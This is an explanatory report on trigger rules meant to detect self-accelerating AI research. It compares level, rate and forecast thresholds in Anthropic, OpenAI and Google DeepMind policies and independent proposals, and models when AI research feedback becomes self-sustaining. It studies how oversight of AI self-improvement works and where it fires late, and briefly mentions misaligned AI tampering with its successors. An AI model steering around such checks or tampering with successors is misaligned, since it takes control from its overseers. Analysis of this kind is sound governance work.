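# Level-Based and Rate-Based Triggers for Detecting Self-Accelerating AI Progress

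## Self-accelerating AI progress and the triggers meant to catch it

Self-accelerating AI progress is progress that speeds up because AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He had a single machine in mind, but AI companies have so far seen models take over one research task after another, and no particular day marks the start of the feedback loop.

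A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards, a slowdown or a halt once a stated condition holds. Triggers are needed mainly because laws, security measures and tests for dangerous abilities take months or years to prepare. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that institutions may not speed up along with the research. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year before, according to the news agency AP (2026). The figure comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published by METR, an independent evaluator.

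### How AI research can feed on itself

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (largely writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. They found AI useful at every stage but to very different degrees, with coding furthest along. They found little data on how well AI can monitor a large training run and fix it when something breaks.

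Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article from mid-2026, reports figures from inside the company. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved roughly a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

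The evidence is mixed on how well models choose what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked models to suggest a better one. The best model beat the human choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% five months earlier. But in a separate set of moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

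None of these figures measures the speed of AI progress. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, adds that coding is only part of a researcher's job. The relevant measure is researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a human researcher's effective work. It can be far lower than the speedup on a single task because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI cuts that half to nothing, the project finishes only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into one such limit, because its people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

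A feedback loop forms when better models speed up the research that leads to the next models. Forethought distinguishes three loops, which run through software, chip design and the building of chip factories. They differ mainly in how long each cycle takes. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a factory takes years. A sudden acceleration would therefore most likely come through software.

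A closed loop does not necessarily keep accelerating, because research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Feedback is self-sustaining when each gain in AI capability speeds up research more than this growing difficulty slows it. Otherwise, automating research brings a burst of faster progress that later fades. Forethought estimated a roughly 50% chance that software alone would sustain the acceleration, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. A burst that will fade can look the same in its first months as one that will keep building, which makes triggers harder to design.

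### The inputs to progress and two ways to measure it

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) attributes AI progress to more computation and better software. Training compute is the computation used to train a model. Software progress is the improvement that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods when training compute stays the same. By one estimate that Forethought cites, software progress halved the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range 5 to 14 months).

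Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from software progress. A developer that uses three times as much computation as last year, with methods that need half as much for the same result, has six times the effective compute. So if training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software progress has to more than double in speed before progress as a whole doubles. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

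Experiment compute, the computation researchers use to test their ideas, also limits AI progress. A company that suddenly has ten times as many (automated) researchers still has the same chips to run their experiments on.

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

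A capability index instead combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

### Level, rate and acceleration

The table below follows an imaginary index over five years.

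| End of year | Score (level) | Gain over the year (rate) | Change in the gain (acceleration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | – |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 130 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 150 | 20 | +10 |
| 5 | 170 | 20 | 0 |

The level rises at a constant rate through year 3, and the rate doubles in year 4. The acceleration factor is the current rate divided by the rate in a baseline period, a stretch of past progress chosen for comparison. With years 1 to 3 as the baseline, the acceleration factor in year 4 is 2. Year 4 therefore brings two baseline-years of progress, where a baseline-year is the amount of progress made in one year at the baseline rate. In year 5, progress continues at twice the baseline rate but no longer speeds up, so the acceleration factor stays at 2. The table would show progress that feeds on itself ever more strongly only if the factor kept rising.

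The real index has changed in a similar way. Epoch AI finds that the best scores rose by 6 points a year among older models and by 14 points a year after September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A straight line fits each group, so the pace jumped once and then held through mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the jump to changes in how companies trained their models and to the extra computation that models used while answering, so the jump can be explained without AI systems doing research. An acceleration therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own progress, and someone has to establish the cause separately.

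Exponential growth makes acceleration harder to see. If the time horizon doubles every year, from one hour to two, four and eight, the yearly gains are one, two and four hours, and the curve bends sharply upward on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance, the curve is a straight line because the doubling time is constant. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year without any acceleration on the logarithmic scale.

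Acceleration on this scale means that the doubling time gets shorter. Anthropic puts the more recent doubling time at about four months, so task length grows about eightfold each year. Dividing the earlier doubling time of seven months by four gives an acceleration factor of 1.75. A rule that required a factor of 2 would not have fired, because the doubling time would have to fall to three and a half months.

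An acceleration can also be hard to see on a logarithmic chart. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plots the revenue of leading AI companies and gets a line that looks nearly straight, although revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual pace of eightfold in early 2026. Todd attributes the acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The growth rate of the total can rise in this way even if neither company's growth rate does.

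### What a trigger consists of

Anthropic writes that a credible pause in AI development needs clear terms for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met. More generally, a usable trigger needs a quantity to watch, a threshold, an agreed kind of evidence, a person or body to decide, and a response.

Suppose a company promises to stop training larger models as soon as one of its models reaches a time horizon of 40 hours on METR's tests. The board decides whether this has happened, and training resumes once an outside reviewer approves new safeguards. This rule has all five parts but still fails, because METR has warned since May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The board would have no sound evidence for its decision.

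If a rule does not settle in advance who decides whether a threshold has been crossed, a company can go on working while the question stays open. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, almost four months later.

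Triggers differ most in what they measure. A level trigger fires when AI reaches a stated capability, regardless of the speed of progress. A level trigger set at 150 on the imaginary index fires at the end of year 4. A rate trigger fires when observed progress reaches a stated multiple of its earlier speed. With a multiple of 2 and yearly readings, it also fires at the end of year 4, when the 20-point gain is recorded.

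A forecast trigger fires when a projection reaches a stated level or rate within a stated time, such as a score of 150 within twelve months. At the end of year 3, a forecaster who extends the old trend expects a score of 140 after one year and 150 after two. The trigger does not fire, but the score reaches 150 twelve months later. A forecast can give earlier warning, but one that assumes steady progress will miss the acceleration it was meant to catch. Actual policies can mix the types of trigger. According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress is met if the company either observes the doubling or expects it.

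### Why a rate comes late and a level may be the wrong one

Measuring a level takes one reading of an index, measuring a rate takes two, and detecting a change in the rate takes at least three, even with perfect measurements. Real measurements are imprecise; Epoch AI, for example, scores GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves 3.5 points in three months, so the uncertainty about one model's score is about as large as a quarter's progress.

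Anthropic's own examples show that a few data points can mislead. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of twelve hours a year after that. Task length therefore grew by a factor of about 22 in the first year and eight in the second. Judged by these three models alone, progress slowed, but the wider data support the article's conclusion that it sped up.

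The detection delay is the time between the start of an acceleration and the moment a rule reports it. In one analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration of its index to April 2024, using data that included a model from November 2025, some 19 months later. No detection rule was running, and an earlier analysis might well have found the change sooner. Progress continues at the faster rate during a delay, so six months at twice the baseline rate bring as much progress as a year at the baseline rate.

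A level trigger can avoid this delay because whoever sets it can place the threshold below the point at which they expect trouble. On the imaginary index, a threshold of 130 would have fired at the end of year 3, just before the jump. But it is hard to know that 130 is the right number. If the old pace had continued, the same rule would have stopped work even though there was no acceleration. A threshold can also be too high. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research by itself. In that case, a rule that waited for full automation would fire only after the acceleration had happened.

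Better tests of research skill would help only partly. Chan and colleagues caution that a company can learn from rising benchmark scores that automated research is getting closer without learning how far away it is. A rate trigger doesn't require a theory of which skill matters, because it measures the speed-up itself, but when it fires, part of the time it was meant to protect has already passed.

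## What existing and proposed triggers say

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a safety policy with thresholds for AI that does AI research, and each company can revise its own policy. Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research three times between February and July 2026. Most of the texts mix level, rate and forecast triggers, sometimes within one sentence, so they are easier to analyze clause by clause.

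### How Anthropic settled on a doubled rate

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research. The lower, AI R&D-4, was a level trigger that a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. The higher, AI R&D-5, was a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Two years of such growth in one year would cross the threshold. That is an increase of about 1,200-fold (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

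Anthropic calculated the 35 by multiplying three yearly factors: 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If Anthropic had used 2 instead, the threshold would have been about 550, less than half as high.

The growth would count if Anthropic "observed or projected" it, so AI R&D-5 was both a rate trigger and a forecast trigger. Anthropic had in mind acceleration caused by models, but the calculation did not account for the cause, so a developer could have produced the same number by buying far more chips.

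Under version 2.1, Anthropic had to act as if a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. For AI research, it was enough to show that the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models could do such tasks, this test could no longer rule the threshold out. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but added that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked.

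Version 3.0 replaced the whole policy two weeks later but kept the doubling, now worded as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that aggregate AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic settled on aggregate capabilities. This trigger probably fires later than one based on researcher productivity, because researchers who get twice as much done still share the same chips for their experiments.

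Version 3.4, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. A company can cross its threshold for AI research by either of two routes. One is a level trigger: Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. That is a far higher bar than one entry-level researcher. The other route is a doubled rate of progress, with several conditions attached:

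- Anthropic must "observe or expect" aggregate capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. Observing is a rate trigger and expecting is a forecast trigger.
- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity.
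- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely. This is a forecast too, and it applies even when Anthropic has already measured the doubling.

For the rate to double, a ninefold yearly gain in effective compute would have to become 81-fold (9 × 9).

The July revision also settled a case raised in discussion. Suppose that research without AI slows to half its old pace because good ideas are running out, and that AI tools then double that slower pace. Progress is back to its old rate and the acceleration factor is 1, although half of the progress depends on AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling the speed-up from AI. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and admits that this has been hard to put into words. The drawback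 of the decision is that if the slowdown ends first, the acceleration will start when AI already does much of the research.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the doubling was still the test on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expected progress.

### OpenAI's fivefold rate

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This is a level trigger that roughly measures researcher uplift, and OpenAI could cross it even if overall progress had not sped up.

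A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough. The "leading indicator", a superhuman research-scientist agent, is a level trigger. The "lagging indicator" is a rate trigger with an acceleration factor of 5. It is met if the model brings about a new model generation in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a four-week step as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. This implies a 2024 baseline of about twenty weeks per generation.

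Neither indicator is triggered by a forecast, so OpenAI would not cross the threshold just by expecting to reach the fivefold rate next quarter. The labels imply that a superhuman agent would come before the acceleration. METR questioned that order in its review of Anthropic's February risk report.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both indicators fire too late. According to the post, a warning is of little use once a model does research better than the best people. The post estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the lagging indicator fired, assuming that "several months" means six and that the rate jumps straight from 1 to 5 and stays there.

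On those assumptions the sum is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 baseline-years, so "three" is rounded up. But any gradual rise adds to the total. If the rate climbed evenly from 1 to 5 over two months, it would average 3 and add half a baseline-year, which brings the total to exactly three. A climb that took a year would add three baseline-years, for 5.5 in all. The objection survives the correction, then, and the post's figure is too low if the acceleration builds slowly. (If "several" means three months, an instant jump gives only 1.25.)

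A factor of 5 also leaves a large gap below it. At a steady fourfold rate, the lagging indicator never fires.

The post's other main complaint is that nobody could measure whether the condition holds. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare releases, or specify the number of months. It also gives no benchmark or test method for the leading indicator. The post adds that even the best-measured trend is uncertain, citing an Epoch AI estimate for the efficiency of pre-training algorithms with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Some of that error should cancel if the same method measures both 2024 and the present. The missing definitions matter more, because without them outsiders can't check OpenAI's verdict. According to the post, outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

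In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2025 wording on self-improvement presumably still applies.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law. It sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, all based on the model's abilities rather than the speed of progress. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. The fivefold rule appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI keeps for practices that can go beyond what the law requires.

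### Google DeepMind's own speed-up as evidence

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. Each is the smallest set of abilities that would let a model cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody took precautions. The levels for machine-learning research mark the points where a model's research ability could weaken society's capacity to manage AI risks in general.

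By that definition these are level triggers, but Google DeepMind may also use its own progress at speeding up research as evidence that a model has reached one. It doesn't do this for misuse, because outsiders may work harder than the company's own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. Few outsiders are likely to put more effort into machine-learning research than Google does, so its own experience is a fair guide to what the models can do. The company therefore doesn't have to rely on test tasks alone, but this evidence comes late, as it does with a rate trigger.

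Google DeepMind also uses a forecast, setting an "alert threshold" below each critical level to warn if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the safety margin becomes too thin, the company may test more often or move the threshold. It may also move the threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. Because the company can reset the threshold in this way, reaching it commits the company to little more than investigating.

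Google DeepMind was still using its capability levels in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

### Proposals to stop earlier

Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a research note published by Forethought, sets a danger threshold and places the triggers before it. The threshold is AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the training compute needed for a given result had been halving every twelve months, it would halve every four. That is an eightfold gain in a year on the same chips, which Davidson compares to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Davidson thinks reaching this speed would probably take AI that can automate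 more than 75% of research tasks.

Davidson proposes a rate trigger under which companies would pause after three years' worth of software progress in 18 months or less, if AI is plausibly the cause. Davidson chose a long period so that a lucky streak would be less likely to set off the trigger. If AI is very likely the cause, the pause would come earlier, after one year's worth of progress in six months. If the cause is unclear, the company would still pause temporarily while it investigates.

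How long this takes depends on the size of the jump. If the rate goes from 1 to *r* overnight, the extra progress takes 1.5/(*r* − 1) years to add up to 1.5 baseline-years. The trigger therefore fires after 18 months if the speed doubles, nine months if it triples, and four and a half months if it quintuples. OpenAI's lagging indicator would fire after six months in the last case (if "several" means six) and would not fire in the other two.

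Davidson's other warning sign is a level trigger, meant for an acceleration too sudden for measurements of the rate to catch. The sign is an AI system that can do so many research tasks by itself that it might soon triple the pace of software progress. A company could test a model on ten such tasks and treat five successes as the limit. The test only has to be strict enough that a model scoring below the limit could not plausibly triple the pace; it doesn't have to predict how much a model would speed up research. False alarms are therefore likely, so Davidson proposes that a company that reaches the limit pause, give a few employees access to the model and run a randomised trial of its effect on their work. If the company decides to continue, it reviews the decision every month for six months.

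Davidson's trigger measures only software progress, while Anthropic's measures progress in aggregate capabilities. Cotra estimates that software progress must run 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of overall progress, would then be reached at about the speed of software progress that Davidson considers dangerous. Davidson's warning threshold, a doubling of software progress, would be reached earlier. The match is approximate because the baselines differ.

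The LessWrong post proposes a pure level trigger, a halt when the 50% time horizon on METR's tests passes two months, with an independent body as judge. The author reasons that a good researcher needs about two months, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. He or she concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary and cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance.

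With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the post expects roughly two years to prepare before time horizons reach its red line of two months. That looks too long. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of twelve hours, which would have to double 4.9 times to reach 350, and that takes about 17 months. The two-year estimate holds only if a month is counted as 24 hours a day, but time horizons count working time. The proposal also has the weakness the post criticises OpenAI for, because METR's present tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours and the red line is more than twenty times higher.

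### What each trigger requires once a model crosses it

The table sets the clauses beside the action that each calls for.

| Trigger | Condition | Kind | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-4 | AI does all the work of an entry-level researcher | Level | Protection against theft by non-state attackers, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
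| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-5 | Two baseline-years in one year | Rate or forecast | At least protection against theft by states, and probably a written case |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI can replace the whole research staff | Level | Security projects, monitoring and an externally reviewed risk report |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Doubled rate, observed or expected | Rate or forecast, plus a forecast of further acceleration | The same |
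| OpenAI, High | Like a mid-career assistant for every researcher | Level | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent | Level | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical | A generation in one fifth of the time, for several months | Rate | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Critical level for machine-learning research | Level, with its own speed-up as possible evidence | Adequate security; further safeguards before public or high-risk internal use |
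| Davidson | Three years of software progress in 18 months | Rate | Pause unless protective measures are in place |
| Davidson | AI does many research tasks by itself | Level | The same |
| LessWrong post | Two-month time horizon | Level | Halt |

OpenAI's halt could be short because, read literally, it ends once the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI separately requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model. It first applied the Critical label on 1 September 2026, to Astra, for cybersecurity, which has the same halt clause. OpenAI still released Astra, and *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for the release.

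Anthropic's response has weakened since 2025. The company had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. For a model past the threshold, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems, and regularly test Claude's behaviour. It recommends much more for the industry, including security that could hold off the strongest plausible attackers, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

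Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, while its own precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It also says that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but does not commit to one.

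Google DeepMind allows further development of a model past its critical research level as long as security is adequate. It requires safeguards against harmful behaviour only before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk use inside the company.

The size of the response helps explain the choice of trigger. Anthropic can act on an expectation of doubling because a false alarm would lead only to some extra security work and an outside review. A false alarm at OpenAI could stop development, which helps explain why its trigger requires a fivefold rate and a wait of several months. Davidson asks for both an early trigger and a pause. To resume, a company would need security that can withstand attacks by a state and by its own best models, precautions that keep misaligned AI from tampering with its successors, and a responsible outside party to approve the riskiest decisions. Davidson also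 suggests a speed limit, under which a company would work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster.

Competition can loosen several of these rules. Davidson's speed limit has an exception for a company that would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. In 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI has a similar clause, with conditions such as publicly acknowledging the change. A company acting alone may therefore have little reason to keep a strict trigger. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

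## Finding the level at which AI research sustains its own acceleration

The level triggers at Anthropic and OpenAI fire at roughly full automation of AI research, while Davidson's fires earlier. None of them is based on a measurement of where feedback becomes self-sustaining. A trigger slightly below that point would be easy to justify, because beyond it progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds staff or chips. A standard economic model of research shows what that point depends on.

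### A growth model with research as its input

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computation needed for the same result. Let L stand for research input, the amount of research going on at a given time. Then

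growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) is above zero and describes how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

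With a fixed number of researchers, progress therefore slows. To keep the growth rate constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is the returns to software research, which Eth and Davidson write as r in their 2025 essay for Forethought. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total makes software four times as efficient.

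Now suppose that AI does all the research. The supply of researchers is the number of chips, C, times the efficiency with which software uses them, so L = C × A. Putting this into the formula gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With the number of chips fixed, if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises and feedback is self-sustaining. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If r is exactly 1, software improves exponentially at a constant rate.

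Forethought illustrates both sides of the condition with an example in which AI researchers each write one paper a month. At first, the chips can run only one researcher. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one case and 1.5 times as many in the other.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (×3) | Months | Papers needed (×1.5) | Months |
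|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

The number of researchers doubles at every step, so progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two. The two cases correspond to an r of about 0.6 and 1.7. If the second pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would happen within eight months.

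Nobody expects growth to become infinite. Ord shows that it can do so in a finite time only if the generation time, the time one pass through the feedback loop takes, shrinks towards zero fast enough. For example, if every cycle takes at least a week, progress can keep accelerating but always stays finite. Forethought expects training to get shorter, because a company whose training becomes 30 times as efficient could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a model ten times as large. Ord adds that the mathematical model of growth covers the amount of AI labour but leaves out growth in its intelligence. It is therefore closer to a lower bound on what might happen.

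Progress can be fast on either side of the threshold, r = 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. Near the threshold, the two sides are hard to tell apart. Each doubling takes 8% longer than the last if r is 0.9 and 6% less time if r is 1.1, but current estimates of the doubling time are uncertain by much more than that.

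### When AI does only part of the research

Suppose that research consists of many equally important tasks and that AI does a share s of them. A simple way to combine human and AI work (economists call it a Cobb–Douglas function) is to assume that 1% more AI labour raises research input by s%. Software efficiency then raises research input more weakly, and the exponent on A changes from λ − β to λs − β. The condition for self-sustaining feedback becomes

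r × s > 1

Feedback therefore becomes self-sustaining once AI does a 1/r share of the research. That share is half if r is 2 and 80% if r is 1.25. If r is below 1, even full automation is not enough.

AI's share of the work grows as models improve, which also speeds up progress. Progress can therefore accelerate for a long time while r × s is below 1, then stop accelerating once AI has taken over all the tasks it can do. The formula also assumes that extra AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. If some essential tasks still require humans, Amdahl's law applies and AI research reaches the threshold later.

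Other feedback loops could make acceleration self-sustaining sooner. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes research in other sectors and the extra income that pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere makes growth mathematically infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a roughly 65% chance that better chip technology would sustain acceleration by itself and an 80% chance that chip production would, both higher than its estimate for software. These loops are slower, but a trigger based on software alone could still come too late.

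### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers estimate r by comparing the past growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Forethought takes most of its figures from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for effort. The last column below shows the share of research AI would have to do for each figure, calculated with the simple formula above.

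| Field | Central estimate of r | Share needed (1/r) |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 71% |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Never enough |
| Learning from fewer examples by trial and error | 1.6 | 63% |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 29% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 91% |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | 25% |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's cases, but the estimate for it ranges from 0.8, where no level would be enough, to 2.4, where the threshold is 42%. The cruder figure for algorithms in general is a median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

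Forethought then adjusts r for what these figures leave out. Improvements made after the main training run, and methods that let models run faster, could as much as double r. New abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, could roughly double it again. The best guess is then between 1 and 4. But all the data come from years when researchers' computing power was growing every year, so Forethought lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed number of chips. AI would have to do half of the research to sustain the acceleration if r is 2, and no share would be enough if r is 0.5.

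In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho argues that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year (80% interval 2- to 50-fold), whereas much of the earlier work assumed threefold. Ho expects this correction to raise r several-fold, but it should only about double r, because a tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings and a threefold gain is 1.6. Doubling r would still move the middle of Forethought's range well above 1.

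The value of r also changes, and it has to reach zero when software gets as good as physics allows. Forethought points out that r is more likely to be above 1 when companies automate research if they do it early, while software is still far from those limits.

### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the threshold much as epidemiologists approach an outbreak, which grows if each infection causes more than one other. Burtsev's recursive reproduction number is

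R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the gain in later research productivity from a small improvement in AI's research ability, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next model. σ (sigma) is the productivity lost because research has become harder. Suppose an improvement could make later research 6% more productive, half of that gain is lost before it reaches the next model, and research becomes 2% harder. Then R is 0.5 × 6 / 2 = 1.5, and small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If R is below 1, they fade. The condition r × s > 1 is essentially the same comparison.

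Feedback can therefore become self-sustaining before any acceleration shows. Suppose that R has just reached 1.06 and that an improvement takes six months to lead to better research. A small gain then grows by at most 6% every half-year and needs about six years to double. Nobody would notice this growth in a series of benchmark scores. A rate trigger can thus fail to fire when feedback is already self-sustaining, and the feedback may not become visible until R rises further or the cycle shortens.

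Fast progress can also occur without self-sustaining feedback. If a company hires more people or buys more chips, it improves its models faster, but it also uses up the easier ideas faster, and in Burtsev's basic model R stays the same. Feedback still speeds up progress when R is below the threshold of 1. In one simulation where R never reached 1, feedback shortened the time to AGI (AI with broadly human-level ability) by 2.7 years, from 24 years to about 21.

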